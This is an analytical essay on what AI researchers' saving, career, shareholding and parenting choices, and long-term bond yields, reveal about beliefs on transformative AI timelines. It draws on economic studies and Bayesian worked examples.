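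|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 21% |
| 15% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 33% |

In the last three rows, Elena assigns the same 60% chance to transformative AI arriving on the same date. When she considers extinction, abundance and job loss equally likely, she saves almost what she would have saved if she had never heard of AI. Moving ten percentage points of probability from job loss to the other two outcomes nearly ends her saving, while moving ten points to job loss raises her saving by more than half. How she divides the remaining probability between extinction and abundance makes no difference, so Soares and Musk could have the same savings rate.

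Savings rates can't be used to rank people's timelines. If Elena saw a 20% chance of transformative AI, with job loss making up half of that chance, she would save about 26%. That is more than she would save in one of the cases with a 60% chance and less than in another.

How much Elena saves depends heavily on what happens after she loses her job. If the government paid her 60 a year instead of 20, the Elena with equal chances would want to borrow about 10 a year. If it paid 20 but her savings tripled in value, she would save 38%. Neither change has anything to do with when AI arrives, and reasonable people disagree about both.

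A simple rule for people with short timelines is to multiply their usual saving by the chance that transformative AI will not come before they retire. Under this rule, Elena would save 8% in all three cases, because it ignores the risk to her wages. Without that risk, if her only reason to save were the 40% chance of an ordinary life, she would want to borrow 50 a year. At 45 she would still have 20 years of wages to repay the debt and prepare for retirement.

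Those later wages also limit how much Elena loses if she is wrong. If she saves nothing until 45 and AI never comes, she can spend about 74 a year for the rest of her life instead of 80. With a decent return on savings, the loss would be larger, because the earliest contributions grow for the longest. Still, a young researcher who stops saving risks a somewhat poorer life, not destitution. A 60-year-old who did the same would show much firmer belief.

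### Keeping a reserve

Elena's model assumes that she knows the four outcomes and their date. Someone who doubts their own forecast has another reason to keep money they can get to quickly. The discussion *Rational retirement plans* applies this to people with short timelines, arguing that they might reasonably save less for retirement but should not stop entirely, because reaching old age with nothing would be so bad. A large sum could also let them leave their jobs to work on AI safety when it mattered most.

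Anyone who looked only at pension contributions would miss this kind of saving. A researcher could stop paying into a 401(k), put the same money in an ordinary brokerage account and have just as much saved. The switch would show that the researcher wanted access to the money sooner.

Saving less would also be a mistake in some cases. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributes. The employee changes jobs two years later, when the employer's share is fully hers, and withdraws everything. After the 10% early-withdrawal penalty, she has $1.35 for each dollar of pay she put in, before the income tax she would have owed on her wages anyway. So even someone who expects the world to end in five years should usually take the employer's money. Someone who refuses it either expects the end much sooner or, more probably, has not done the calculation.

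### Fear of nuclear war

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, when American intelligence wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, declined RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because neither expected to live to collect it. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes this account from Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*.

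The refusal cost them money, so it is good evidence that they meant what they said, but it is poor evidence about the danger. Ellsberg had access to secret estimates, which were badly wrong, and he lived to 92, dying in 2023. That doesn't prove the risk was small, since the world may have been lucky. But the two young men based their pension decisions on information their colleagues also had, so their choices did not independently confirm it.

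In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) tested whether fear of nuclear war had affected saving across the United States. He reasoned that people who expect a shorter future are less willing to postpone spending, so he added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for predicting American saving since the Second World War. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows its judgement of the danger as minutes to midnight. Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive. Any effect of fear was hard to isolate because the *Bulletin* had moved the clock only 11 times by 1984, and many other influences on saving, such as inflation and the growth of Social Security, changed over the same decades.

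In a later paper, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), Slemrod compared countries instead. Private saving was lower by about four percentage points of income in countries where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher. The United States fit the pattern well, since Americans were unusually afraid of war and saved unusually little.

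The estimate is too large to take literally. If a country saves 10% of its income, and an extra tenth of its people came to expect war and stopped saving, the national rate would fall by only one point. A four-point fall would require that tenth to run down their wealth very quickly, or everybody else to become more frightened too. Differences between countries in pensions, taxes and access to credit are a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

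*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be living beyond their income. Past changes in their saving also fit the theory that people save less when they expect disaster, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These relationships remained after controlling for demographic, economic and psychological differences.

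This survey evidence is the closest precedent for inferring AI researchers' beliefs from their savings, and the relationship has the expected sign. But it is only a correlation, so fear may not be what reduces saving. Losing a job, for example, may make a person both gloomier about the world and unable to save, and controlling for a few survey questions about personality and income cannot remove every such difference. Many AI researchers differ from other workers in both outlook and saving, because they are young, live in expensive cities and have jobs that make them think about catastrophe.

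The national figures also show that stated fears can have little effect on behaviour. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. Most Americans expected any such war to be nuclear. If those odds persisted, money saved for 30 years would have had only about a one in eight chance of escaping a war. Yet 401(k) plans spread quickly through American workplaces in the 1980s. By 1989 the share who saw at least a 50% chance of war had fallen to 29%, but Americans were saving a smaller part of their income than in 1983.

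Some savings would have kept value after a world war that left survivors, and other causes were pushing saving down. Even so, half the population could hardly have been acting on the probability it gave pollsters. An AI worker who reports a 50% chance of doom but keeps paying into a pension may be no more insincere than those people were.

### Expecting a short life

Studies of personal life expectancy have better data, since researchers can follow the same people for years and compare what they expect with how they live. *The Effect of Subjective Survival Probabilities on Retirement and Wealth in the United States* (2006), by David Bloom, David Canning, Michael Moore and Younghwan Song, uses a survey that asked older Americans for their chance of living to 75. Healthier people also tend to earn more, so the economists used only the part of each answer that they could predict from how long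 the respondent's parents had lived. Couples who expected to live longer built up more wealth but did not work for longer.

The method works only if parents' lifespans affect their children's wealth solely through the children's expectations. That is doubtful, because long-lived parents may also have been richer or may leave an inheritance later.

Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle estimated the size of the effect in *YOLO: Mortality Beliefs and Household Finance Puzzles* (2019). Their survey showed that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate them. In a standard model of lifetime saving, these beliefs led the young to save 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs. That figure assumes people act consistently on their beliefs. The survey gave the model some support, since people with more distorted beliefs did save differently,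 but this correlation cannot establish that they respond as strongly as the model predicts.

A medical programme in Malawi came closer to an experiment. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi* (Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler, 2018) compared people who lived near clinics with people who lived further away, before and after the clinics began to offer HIV treatment. Savings and spending on education rose where treatment became available, including in families without HIV. Treatment gave people reason to expect longer lives, so this is stronger evidence that expectations affect saving. But it also made people healthier and reduced the cost of caring for sick relatives, which would have left more to save.

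In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied a large risk that barely affected people's behaviour. The child of someone with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show for certain whether they have, but the paper reported that few people at risk take it. Those who have not been tested make decisions, including when to retire, as if they did not have the disease. People who know they carry the gene behave quite differently.

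This result makes it risky to infer from people's ordinary lives that they think disaster is unlikely. The untested people had good reason to put their risk near 50%, but an observer of their retirement plans would have guessed zero. The economists suggest that people take some comfort in optimistic beliefs and act on them. People who work on AI risk every day have no test that could settle the question. They have less opportunity to avoid the subject than someone who declines a blood test, but may still find it easier to keep a pension than to plan around an early death.

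Evidence about personal death can also understate or overstate how much expectations about AI reduce saving. A parent who expects to die young may save more for the children, but extinction would leave no children to inherit, so expecting it should reduce saving more than expecting illness does. AI might instead leave people unemployed for 35 years, a reason to save that people who expect to die young don't have.

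### A prophecy with a date

The American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that the Rapture, in which God would take believers to heaven, would happen on 21 May 2011, followed by the destruction of the world. To measure his followers' belief, Augenblick, Cunha, Dal Bó and colleagues (2016), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, payable after 21 May.

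Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5 rather than wait for the $500. For someone who cares only about the money, that choice makes sense only if they think they have less than a 1% chance of being able to use the $500. The economists made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also believe the world will end but did not accept Camping's date. The Adventists were willing to wait for moderately larger payments, so neither religious belief in general nor doubt that the economists would pay explains the followers' refusal to wait.

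The study involved only a few dozen volunteers, and it could not fully separate belief from loyalty. A follower who asked for $500 in June would have been admitting doubt to a stranger, and some may have given up the money to avoid that. Still, the study shows that some people act on an extreme belief about the future even when acting otherwise could make them a hundred times as much money.

Almost nobody in AI is as certain of disaster as Camping's followers were. Someone who put the chance of extinction before the payment date at 90% should still have taken the $500, which would be worth $50 on average. To detect a belief of 50%, the economists would have had to offer sums close to $10, and they would then have struggled to distinguish belief in extinction from ordinary impatience.

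An AI company could offer its staff a similar choice over a longer period, between $10,000 now and a larger sum, adjusted for inflation, in 2037. Suppose an employee would ordinarily want $15,000 to wait. If she thinks there is an even chance that money will be worthless by then, she will want $30,000, whether she expects extinction or abundance. But if she also expects to lose her job if money keeps its value, a dollar might be worth twice as much to her in that case. She would then accept $15,000, as would a colleague who has never thought about AI.

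## What AI researchers' careers, shareholdings and family plans show

How much a choice reveals about a person's AI timeline depends on what someone with the opposite timeline would have done in the same position. This also applies to leaving university, selling shares in a fast-growing company or deciding against children, which might seem to reveal more than stopping pension contributions because they are harder to undo.

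### Leaving university and changing jobs

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. She told Forbes in 2025 that she "might not be alive to graduate" because of artificial general intelligence, and that she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and does not plan to go back. According to the blog post *No Fate But What We Make*, Adam Kaufman left a physics and computer science degree at Harvard for Redwood Research, where he works on preventing deceptive behaviour in AI.

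A student who expected transformative AI in 2070 might have done the same if the university would take them back. Suppose Farah has two years of her degree left and a job offer paying $80,000 a year. With the degree, she would earn $100,000 a year for 40 years. Ignoring fees and interest, if she leaves for good and AI changes nothing, she earns $640,000 less over her career. If AI makes money worthless just as she would have graduated, leaving lets her earn $160,000 while money is still useful. On pay alone, she should leave only if she thinks the chance of the second outcome is above 80%.

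If she can return after two years and finish, leaving costs her only $40,000 in a world where AI changes nothing, and the break-even chance falls to 20%. It falls further if she would enjoy the job more than her lectures. Blair had gone to MIT hoping to meet people interested in AI safety and was apparently disappointed, which gave her another reason to leave that didn't depend on AI timelines. People also drop out for reasons unrelated to AI, as Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg did when they left Harvard to build companies.

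Resignations from AI companies are even harder to connect to a date. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who stayed, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of that happening at under 10% over the next ten years. Other important staff who stayed also endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

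Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, so that belief can't explain why one left and the other didn't. More probably, they disagree about whether working at Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely. A group of OpenAI employees started Anthropic as a rival after leaving over safety worries. People who thought the danger was 40 years away but distrusted OpenAI's management could have made the same move. The researchers in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) complained that companies were racing ahead while safety work fell behind, which concerns the order of events rather than their date.

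Joining an AI company is even weaker evidence of a person's timeline than leaving one. The work is interesting, prestigious and extremely well paid, so people may want it even if they don't have short timelines. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of its shares when it listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

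Taking a large pay cut to work on safety is better evidence that a researcher is worried, but even this fits a long timeline, because the researcher may think the problem will take 30 years to solve. The best career evidence about timing is how soon the chosen work has to produce results. A student who gives up a six-year doctorate for a project that matters only if it succeeds by 2028 is acting on a belief about when advanced AI will arrive.

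### Selling, keeping and giving away shares

In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a $500 billion valuation. The Chinese technology site 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) reported that about 75 of them sold $30 million each, the most OpenAI allowed, and that the rest sold about $8.3 million on average. By March 2026, investors valued the company at $730 billion, excluding new investment, so the sellers had missed a gain of a little under 50% on the shares they sold.

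OpenAI employees who sold shares did not necessarily doubt that the company would soon build something transformative. An employee whose whole fortune is in one company should usually sell some of her shares, however hopeful she is. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely to triple or to lose 90% of their value, an average gain of 55%. If she values wealth logarithmically and can keep the proceeds in cash, she should sell 69% of them. Even if she puts the chance of tripling at 75%, she should sell 29%.

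The proportion of shares an employee sells would therefore be more informative than whether they sell, but company rules distort the proportions too. OpenAI let staff sell only shares they had held for two years, which excluded most recent recruits, and some of the 75 people who sold the maximum may have wanted to sell more. Employees of private companies may also owe tax on their shares before they have any chance to sell them (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*), and a sale made to pay that bill is not evidence of what the seller believes about AI.

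Anthropic's staff were less eager to sell. When the company arranged a sale in early 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial report, suggests that some of them expected a better price after a stock market listing. They were right, since the company's valuation rose from $350 billion to about $1.5 trillion by November. But they only had to predict the share price less than a year ahead, which required no opinion about the 2030s.

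Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold exactly 3,378,378 shares at the listing for about $280 million, according to company filings cited in Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The share count equals $250 million divided by $74, the midpoint of the price range Anthropic had advertised nine days earlier. The founders evidently settled on a common sum, so their sales are closer to one decision than to seven independent judgements.

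Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept more than 98% of their shares. Founders often keep shares to keep control, but these seven could sell every ordinary share and still have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, through a special class of stock with no claim on profits (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Keeping control therefore doesn't explain why they held their shares, but other reasons unrelated to AI timelines might. A large sale by the founders might have frightened buyers, and a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, binds them for up to a year.

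Other staff could sell 10% of their locked-up shares as soon as trading began. They don't have to report their sales, so outsiders can't tell how many sold. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). An employee who still owned 90% of her shares in December 2026 may have been barred by contract from selling them. One director, Chris Liddell, bought about $5 million of shares at the listing price, but expecting high profits would be reason enough to do so.

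Charitable pledges are an uncertain guide to believed timelines too. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. For longer-serving employees, the company adds three shares for each one they pledge, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million. Anyone who already intended to give has good reason to use the programme, regardless of when they expect transformative AI to arrive.

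How quickly AI employees give their money away could reveal more about their timelines than how much they give. Many employees will put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants to charities. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Donors who expect extinction or abundance by 2032 should want charities to spend the money within a few years, while donors who expect neither can let it grow. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks a sense of both peril and promise should make AI donors unusually quick, although few earlier technology executives "actually managed to empty the safe". Quick giving wouldn't necessarily indicate short timelines, since a donor who wants to prevent malaria deaths also has no reason to wait.

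### Having children

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in its AI safety club, wrote in *Mourning a life without AI* that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but probably won't get to. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. One reader replied that he should say he doesn't *want* to raise a family because of AI. She put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, so they disagreed mainly about the forecast.

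Readers who took the danger more seriously did not all agree with Jurković. One thought having a child who would probably die at 10 or 20 was a valid choice. This reader had no children for lack of time and money, and would have strongly considered having one with a million dollars. Another had a two-year-old son and thought those two years would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. A third did not want to feel helpless to protect a baby from AI, and looked forward to becoming a parent once AI had made the world safe.

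Hope for a good outcome can thus lead people to delay parenthood as much as fear can. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine may also think that having a first child at 45 will soon be easy, and stop worrying about waiting. Jurković, unusually, expects to have no children even if all goes well, because he thinks raising simulated children would be either hollow or cruel.

Having a child reveals very little about a person's AI timelines. A commenter on *Would you have a baby in 2024* suggested that short timelines should deter people who see the first few years of parenting as a chore and the later ones as the reward. Suppose each of the first four years is as bad for a parent as each of the next 14 is good. If only the parent's enjoyment counts and the yearly risk of extinction is constant, having the child is worthwhile unless that risk is above about 15%. At that rate, the chance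 of extinction before the child turns 18 is about 94%. Parents who care about how long the child will live may set a much lower limit, but plenty of people with short timelines could still reasonably have children. In the same discussion, a parent of four said AI risk would not have changed their decision.

Julia Wise was already a parent when she wrote *Raising children on the eve of AI*, which considers outcomes from mass death to utopia. She compared preparing children for university and a career to training them as blacksmiths in 1750, but added that factories took a long time to replace the old trades. Her timeline affects what she prepares her children for rather than whether she has them, and outsiders rarely see that preparation.

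Childlessness among AI safety researchers also has causes unrelated to AI. Many researchers are in their twenties, when graduates often have no children or no partner. Some have heard the argument, common among effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money), that raising a child is a poor use of both. Nadia Asparouhova describes effective altruists who compare the cost of a child with the number of lives the same money could save through malaria prevention. Other researchers think a baby would leave them less time for safety research. This reason depends partly on their timelines, because someone who expects to have 40 years of useful work can more easily give up a few of them to raise a child.

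No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether their timelines changed their family plans. Research on climate change, a comparable worry, gives little reason to expect a clear effect. Mother Jones' *Climate Scientists Ponder* (2024) reports that research on environmental worry and childbearing has found little consistency between age groups or countries. In one American study, people worried more about how their children would fare than about their children's carbon emissions. In Swedish focus groups, few people had changed their plans or intended to. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes parents outside the industry who now fear AI too, but fear that began after their children were born can't have affected the decision to have them.

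### Which choices separate the beliefs

The table compares these choices with three beliefs about transformative AI. "Good" means abundance and "bad" means extinction.

| Choice | Soon and good | Soon and bad | Not soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at an AI company | Fits | Fits, if the work seems to reduce the danger | Fits |
| Leaves a degree that can be resumed | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the job is attractive |
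| Gives up long training for work that must succeed within a few years | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Resigns and warns of extinction | Fits poorly | Fits | Possible, if the danger seems distant but serious |
| Sells some shares | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Keeps nearly all shares when free to sell | Fits, if wealth will still matter | Fits poorly | Fits, if the company looks profitable |
| Pledges shares to charity | Fits | Fits | Fits |
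| Tells charities to spend the gift at once | Fits | Fits | Possible, if the need is urgent |
| Has a child | Fits | Fits, if a short life seems worth having | Fits |
| Postpones children until after AI arrives | Fits | Fits, if there is some hope of survival | Does not fit |
| Decides against children because of extinction risk | Does not fit | Fits | Fits poorly |

The last two choices separate the beliefs well only because the table includes the person's reason. Without it, an observer would see only that someone has no children, which fits all three columns. Blair's departure from MIT would likewise have looked like an ordinary career move if she had not explained it to a reporter. The choice makes the explanation more credible, but most of the information about timing comes from the explanation.

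Keeping shares they are free to sell suggests that people don't expect advanced AI to arrive soon and go badly, but it doesn't show whether they expect abundance or an ordinary boom. Outsiders will be able to see this choice at Anthropic only when the lock-ups end, and then only for people who have to disclose their trades.

### Who gets noticed, and who applies

The named cases show that some people act on short timelines, but not how many, because a student who leaves MIT for fear of extinction is more newsworthy than one who has the same fear and stays. *No Fate But What We Make* reports that half of Harvard's undergraduates consider the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If that is even roughly right, thousands of students share the worry and very few have left over it. Gold and colleagues count nearly 1,400 AI company employees who signed an open letter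 in July 2026 asking the government to help slow AI down, while only a small number have resigned publicly.

A different bias affects the staff of AI companies as a group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machine learning graduates have short timelines. Half of those 200 join AI companies because the work seems so important to them, compared with a tenth of the other 800. The companies then employ 100 people with short timelines and 80 without. About 56% of their recruits have short timelines, compared with 20% of all the graduates, before any of them has learned anything from the job.

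Even if most AI researchers live as if transformative AI were near, that doesn't show they have seen something inside the companies that outsiders haven't. Some may have, but the same pattern would appear if none had. Recruits who arrived with long timelines and then gave up a house purchase or a doctorate would be better evidence of inside knowledge. But they too might have changed their plans because they spend every day with colleagues who expect transformative AI soon.

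### The charge of hypocrisy

Hedging is the usual explanation for why people who warn that AI may kill everyone also hold AI shares, pay a mortgage and raise children. It is a good answer to the suspicion that they don't mean the warning, provided they think the probability is moderate. Hubinger puts the risk at under 10%, so he has a more than 90% chance of being alive in ten years and needing somewhere to live. Even someone who puts the risk at 50% should plan for the possibility that people survive.

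The reply is too convenient if it excuses everything. Someone whose probability of catastrophe within ten years has risen from 10% to 60% should have changed something, perhaps by giving money away sooner or turning down a job whose rewards would come in 2040. A researcher who claims to be 95% sure the world will end within five years, and then starts seven years of medical training purely for the later salary, either doesn't believe the figure or hasn't thought about what it implies. Jurković, who expects never to buy another pair of winter boots, acts much more consistently with his forecast.

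Employees of AI companies also face the separate accusation that people who think a technology might kill everyone should not be building it, and they can't rebut this by saying they are hedging. Those who stay often reply that having a careful company at the forefront is better than leaving the field to careless ones. Whether or not they are right, they can make this argument while sincerely believing in the danger.

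AI researchers' pay is a reason to be cautious about their beliefs. An employee with $44 million in shares has a motive to think that her company makes AI safer and that AI will soon be powerful enough to justify the share price. Even if she sincerely believes both and arranges her life around them, the money may have influenced her.

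## How far this evidence should move a forecast

Bond yields and researchers' choices are both weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but weak evidence can still justify a small change in a forecast. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if transformative AI is coming divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if it isn't. A person's new odds should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

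### A worked example

Suppose Grace thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years, and then learns that long-term real interest rates are low. If markets are well informed, she thinks the probability of seeing low rates is 20% if transformative AI will arrive in that time and 60% if it won't. If markets are uninformed, she thinks it is 50% in both cases. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

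| Chance that markets are informed | Probability of low rates if AI is coming | Probability of low rates if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Grace's new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 28% |

In the second row, for example, the probability of low rates if AI is coming is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.41.

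Grace should count markets as informed only if traders have a good idea of how likely transformative AI is and rates respond to it as Chow and colleagues predict. If she is 80% sure of the first and 50% sure of the second, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 40% and her forecast falls only to 41%. In a 2026 abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution, Maresca also advises caution about yields, because in his model investors can expect an AI boom while rates stay low.

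Low rates should also affect how much people trust markets. Suppose Hugo's forecast starts at 90% and Irene's at 10%, and both think there is a 50% chance that markets are informed. Using Grace's other numbers, Hugo should lower his forecast to 85% and his trust in markets to 32%. Irene should lower her forecast to 7% and raise her trust to 53%. So Hugo may reasonably take low rates as a sign that traders are missing something, provided he also lowers his forecast a little.

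### What the rise in yields should have changed

If low interest rates are evidence against transformative AI, high rates must be evidence for it. In Grace's example, if markets are informed, the probability of high rates is 0.8 if AI is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. If she is 90% sure that markets are informed, high rates should raise her forecast that AI is coming from 50% to 65%.

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues asked whether people should change their forecasts because markets did not expect very short timelines, and answered "Probably!" The 30-year real yield has since risen from 1.42% to 3.28% in early December 2026, and anyone who took that advice now has to explain how, if at all, the rise should change their forecast.

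They could answer that 3.28% is still low. That may be true, but a yield can be low and still be much weaker evidence than it was. Suppose Grace thinks informed markets would put the 30-year yield at about 2% if transformative AI isn't coming and about 5% if it is. The gap is close to what the 2023 essay's model gives for Cotra's timeline. She is unsure of both figures, so she gives each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a yield of *y*%, the likelihood ratio is then

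e^((*y* − 3.5) × 3/1.5²).

The likelihood ratio is 0.06 for a yield of 1.42% and 0.75 for a yield of 3.28%. If Grace starts from 50% and is certain that markets are informed, the first yield lowers her forecast to 6% and the second only to 43%. She can still treat yields as evidence against transformative AI, but she should have shortened her timeline a lot since 2023.

Another explanation is that deficits and expected rate increases pushed yields up. If Grace attributes one percentage point of the rise to them, she should compare 2.28% with her curves, which gives a forecast of 16%. If she attributes the whole rise to them, her forecast stays at 6%.

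But she then has to look for other causes of the earlier low yields too, because looking for them only when yields rise would bias her forecast towards longer timelines. On his podcast with Fradkin, Benzell attributed the very low rates of 2021 partly to a global glut of saving, as a growing Asian middle class saved for retirement. If such saving was still holding the 30-year yield down by one percentage point in January 2023, Grace's forecast should have fallen to 19% then, not 6%.

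Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that another rise of one percentage point would surprise him, which allows a similar check. The ten-year real yield was then about 1.8% and the 30-year about 2.6%. By early December the ten-year yield had risen by 1.1 points, passing the one-point threshold, and the 30-year by 0.7. Halperin hadn't said which maturity he meant or how far such a rise would move his forecast, so he isn't committed to a particular change.

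### What one researcher's choice is worth

Evidence from a researcher's choice has to pass through two steps, from the choice to the researcher's belief and from the belief to the world. Suppose 30% of researchers with short timelines stop saving for retirement, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that 60% of researchers would have short timelines if transformative AI were coming, and 40% would if it weren't. The probability that a randomly chosen researcher has stopped saving is

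0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22

if AI is coming, and 0.18 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.2, which moves a forecast from 50% to 55%. Learning that this researcher has stopped saving triples the odds that they have a short timeline, but it reveals much less about AI, because many researchers would have short timelines even if they were wrong.

The consistency test applies here too. Someone who would raise their forecast to 55% after meeting a researcher who has stopped saving should lower it to 49% if they instead meet one who still saves. These small downward updates are easy to forget because people rarely notice that a colleague has a pension.

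A case reported in the press is even weaker evidence than one chosen at random. In a hypothetical group of 5,000 researchers, 15 would stop saving if transformative AI were coming and ten would stop if it weren't. A determined journalist would find one of them either way, so the article's existence has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The total number who had stopped would be informative, but a profile of one person doesn't reveal it.

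Halperin's own finances show how easily an observer could misread the first step. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he pays into his 401(k) only the minimum that earns his employer's matching contribution. He was talking about consumption smoothing, and said it used to bother him when fellow graduate students saved for retirement. A student who expects a professor's salary has good reason to spend more now, with or without AI. An observer who saw only Halperin's contributions might think he expects the world to change before he retires.

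He has also moved his research from monetary policy to the economics of AI. He called this the most important asset he had reallocated, but he described the field as full of "low hanging fruit", which would attract an ambitious young economist whatever he believed about AI timelines.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Grace asks ten randomly chosen researchers and finds that all of them have stopped saving. If she multiplies ten ratios of 1.22, she gets about 7.4, and her forecast rises from 50% to 88%. That is correct only if the ten formed their beliefs independently. If they all took their timeline from the same report, so that either all ten have short timelines or none do, she can learn from their choices only whether the report persuaded them. The combined ratio then cannot exceed 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so her forecast should rise no higher than 60%.

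Traders, researchers and forecasters share many of their sources, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If someone shortens their timeline when they see a new measurement, again when Metaculus forecasters react to it, and again when a researcher mentions it in an interview, they have counted one measurement three times.

The same caution applies to the link Andrews and Farboodi found between Metaculus forecasts and bond yields, because forecasters and traders were reacting to the same model releases. If they agree that a release mattered, that is some evidence that it did, but weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

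Low interest rates can also be evidence that a forecaster has already counted. Someone who has lowered their forecast because few bankers and fund managers expect transformative AI should not lower it by the full amount again after seeing that bond prices match those expectations. The prices add new evidence only to the extent that they reflect the knowledge of a better-informed minority.

### How far to defer to markets

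Scott Sumner comes close to accepting what market prices appear to imply. In *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (2026), he described the argument from low rates with approval and rejected models in which an AI boom lowers rates, because he finds their assumptions about income distribution implausible. Someone who agrees with him can use one of the lower rows of the table in Grace's example. The economics blogger Noah Smith reads prices similarly. He argued in *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, another episode of Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, that investors expect significant growth but nothing like a complete upheaval.

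Chow and colleagues are more moderate. They called their argument the best existing "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning a forecast that doesn't depend on the details of the technology, but only one of several models that a forecaster should combine. Halperin still treats it as one model among several. He described markets as "pretty good at predicting the future" in the Mercatus Center interview, but he bases his own timeline mainly on AI research.

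Others would give bond prices almost no weight. The reader of *AGI and the EMH* who objected that most traders have never assigned a probability to transformative AI also called the essay a trap for people who think of prices as a slightly mystical source of information. Share prices can predict a company's success, in this reader's view, because analysts study its products and managers. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* reaches a similar conclusion from the difficulty of profiting on a correct forecast. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis.)

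Chow and colleagues replied to such comments that some large investors had clearly considered the question. They named Cathie Wood, an asset manager who expected human-level AI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. These examples show that some investors think about AI timelines, but not that such investors set bond prices, because both were known for buying shares in technology companies. Similarly, another commenter pointed out that many staff at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, but the firm doesn't make bets on interest rates that last for years.

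The commenters also argued about whether the stock market reacted too slowly to Covid-19. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, although people on the Effective Altruism Forum had been discussing the virus since late January, and one commenter's household was stocking up by 6 February. Defenders of the market answered that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. They added that only one participant in a mid-January forecasting tournament had thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

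At worst, then, markets reacted to Covid a few weeks later than a well-informed minority did. A delay of weeks hardly matters over decades, so the Covid record is a poor reason to ignore a 30-year yield. A better reason for doubt is that many people who expect transformative AI have no prospect of profiting from a correct forecast as share traders who foresaw the pandemic could in March. Together with the doubts about how rates respond, this puts a reasonable estimate nearer to the 30% row of Grace's table than to the 90% row.

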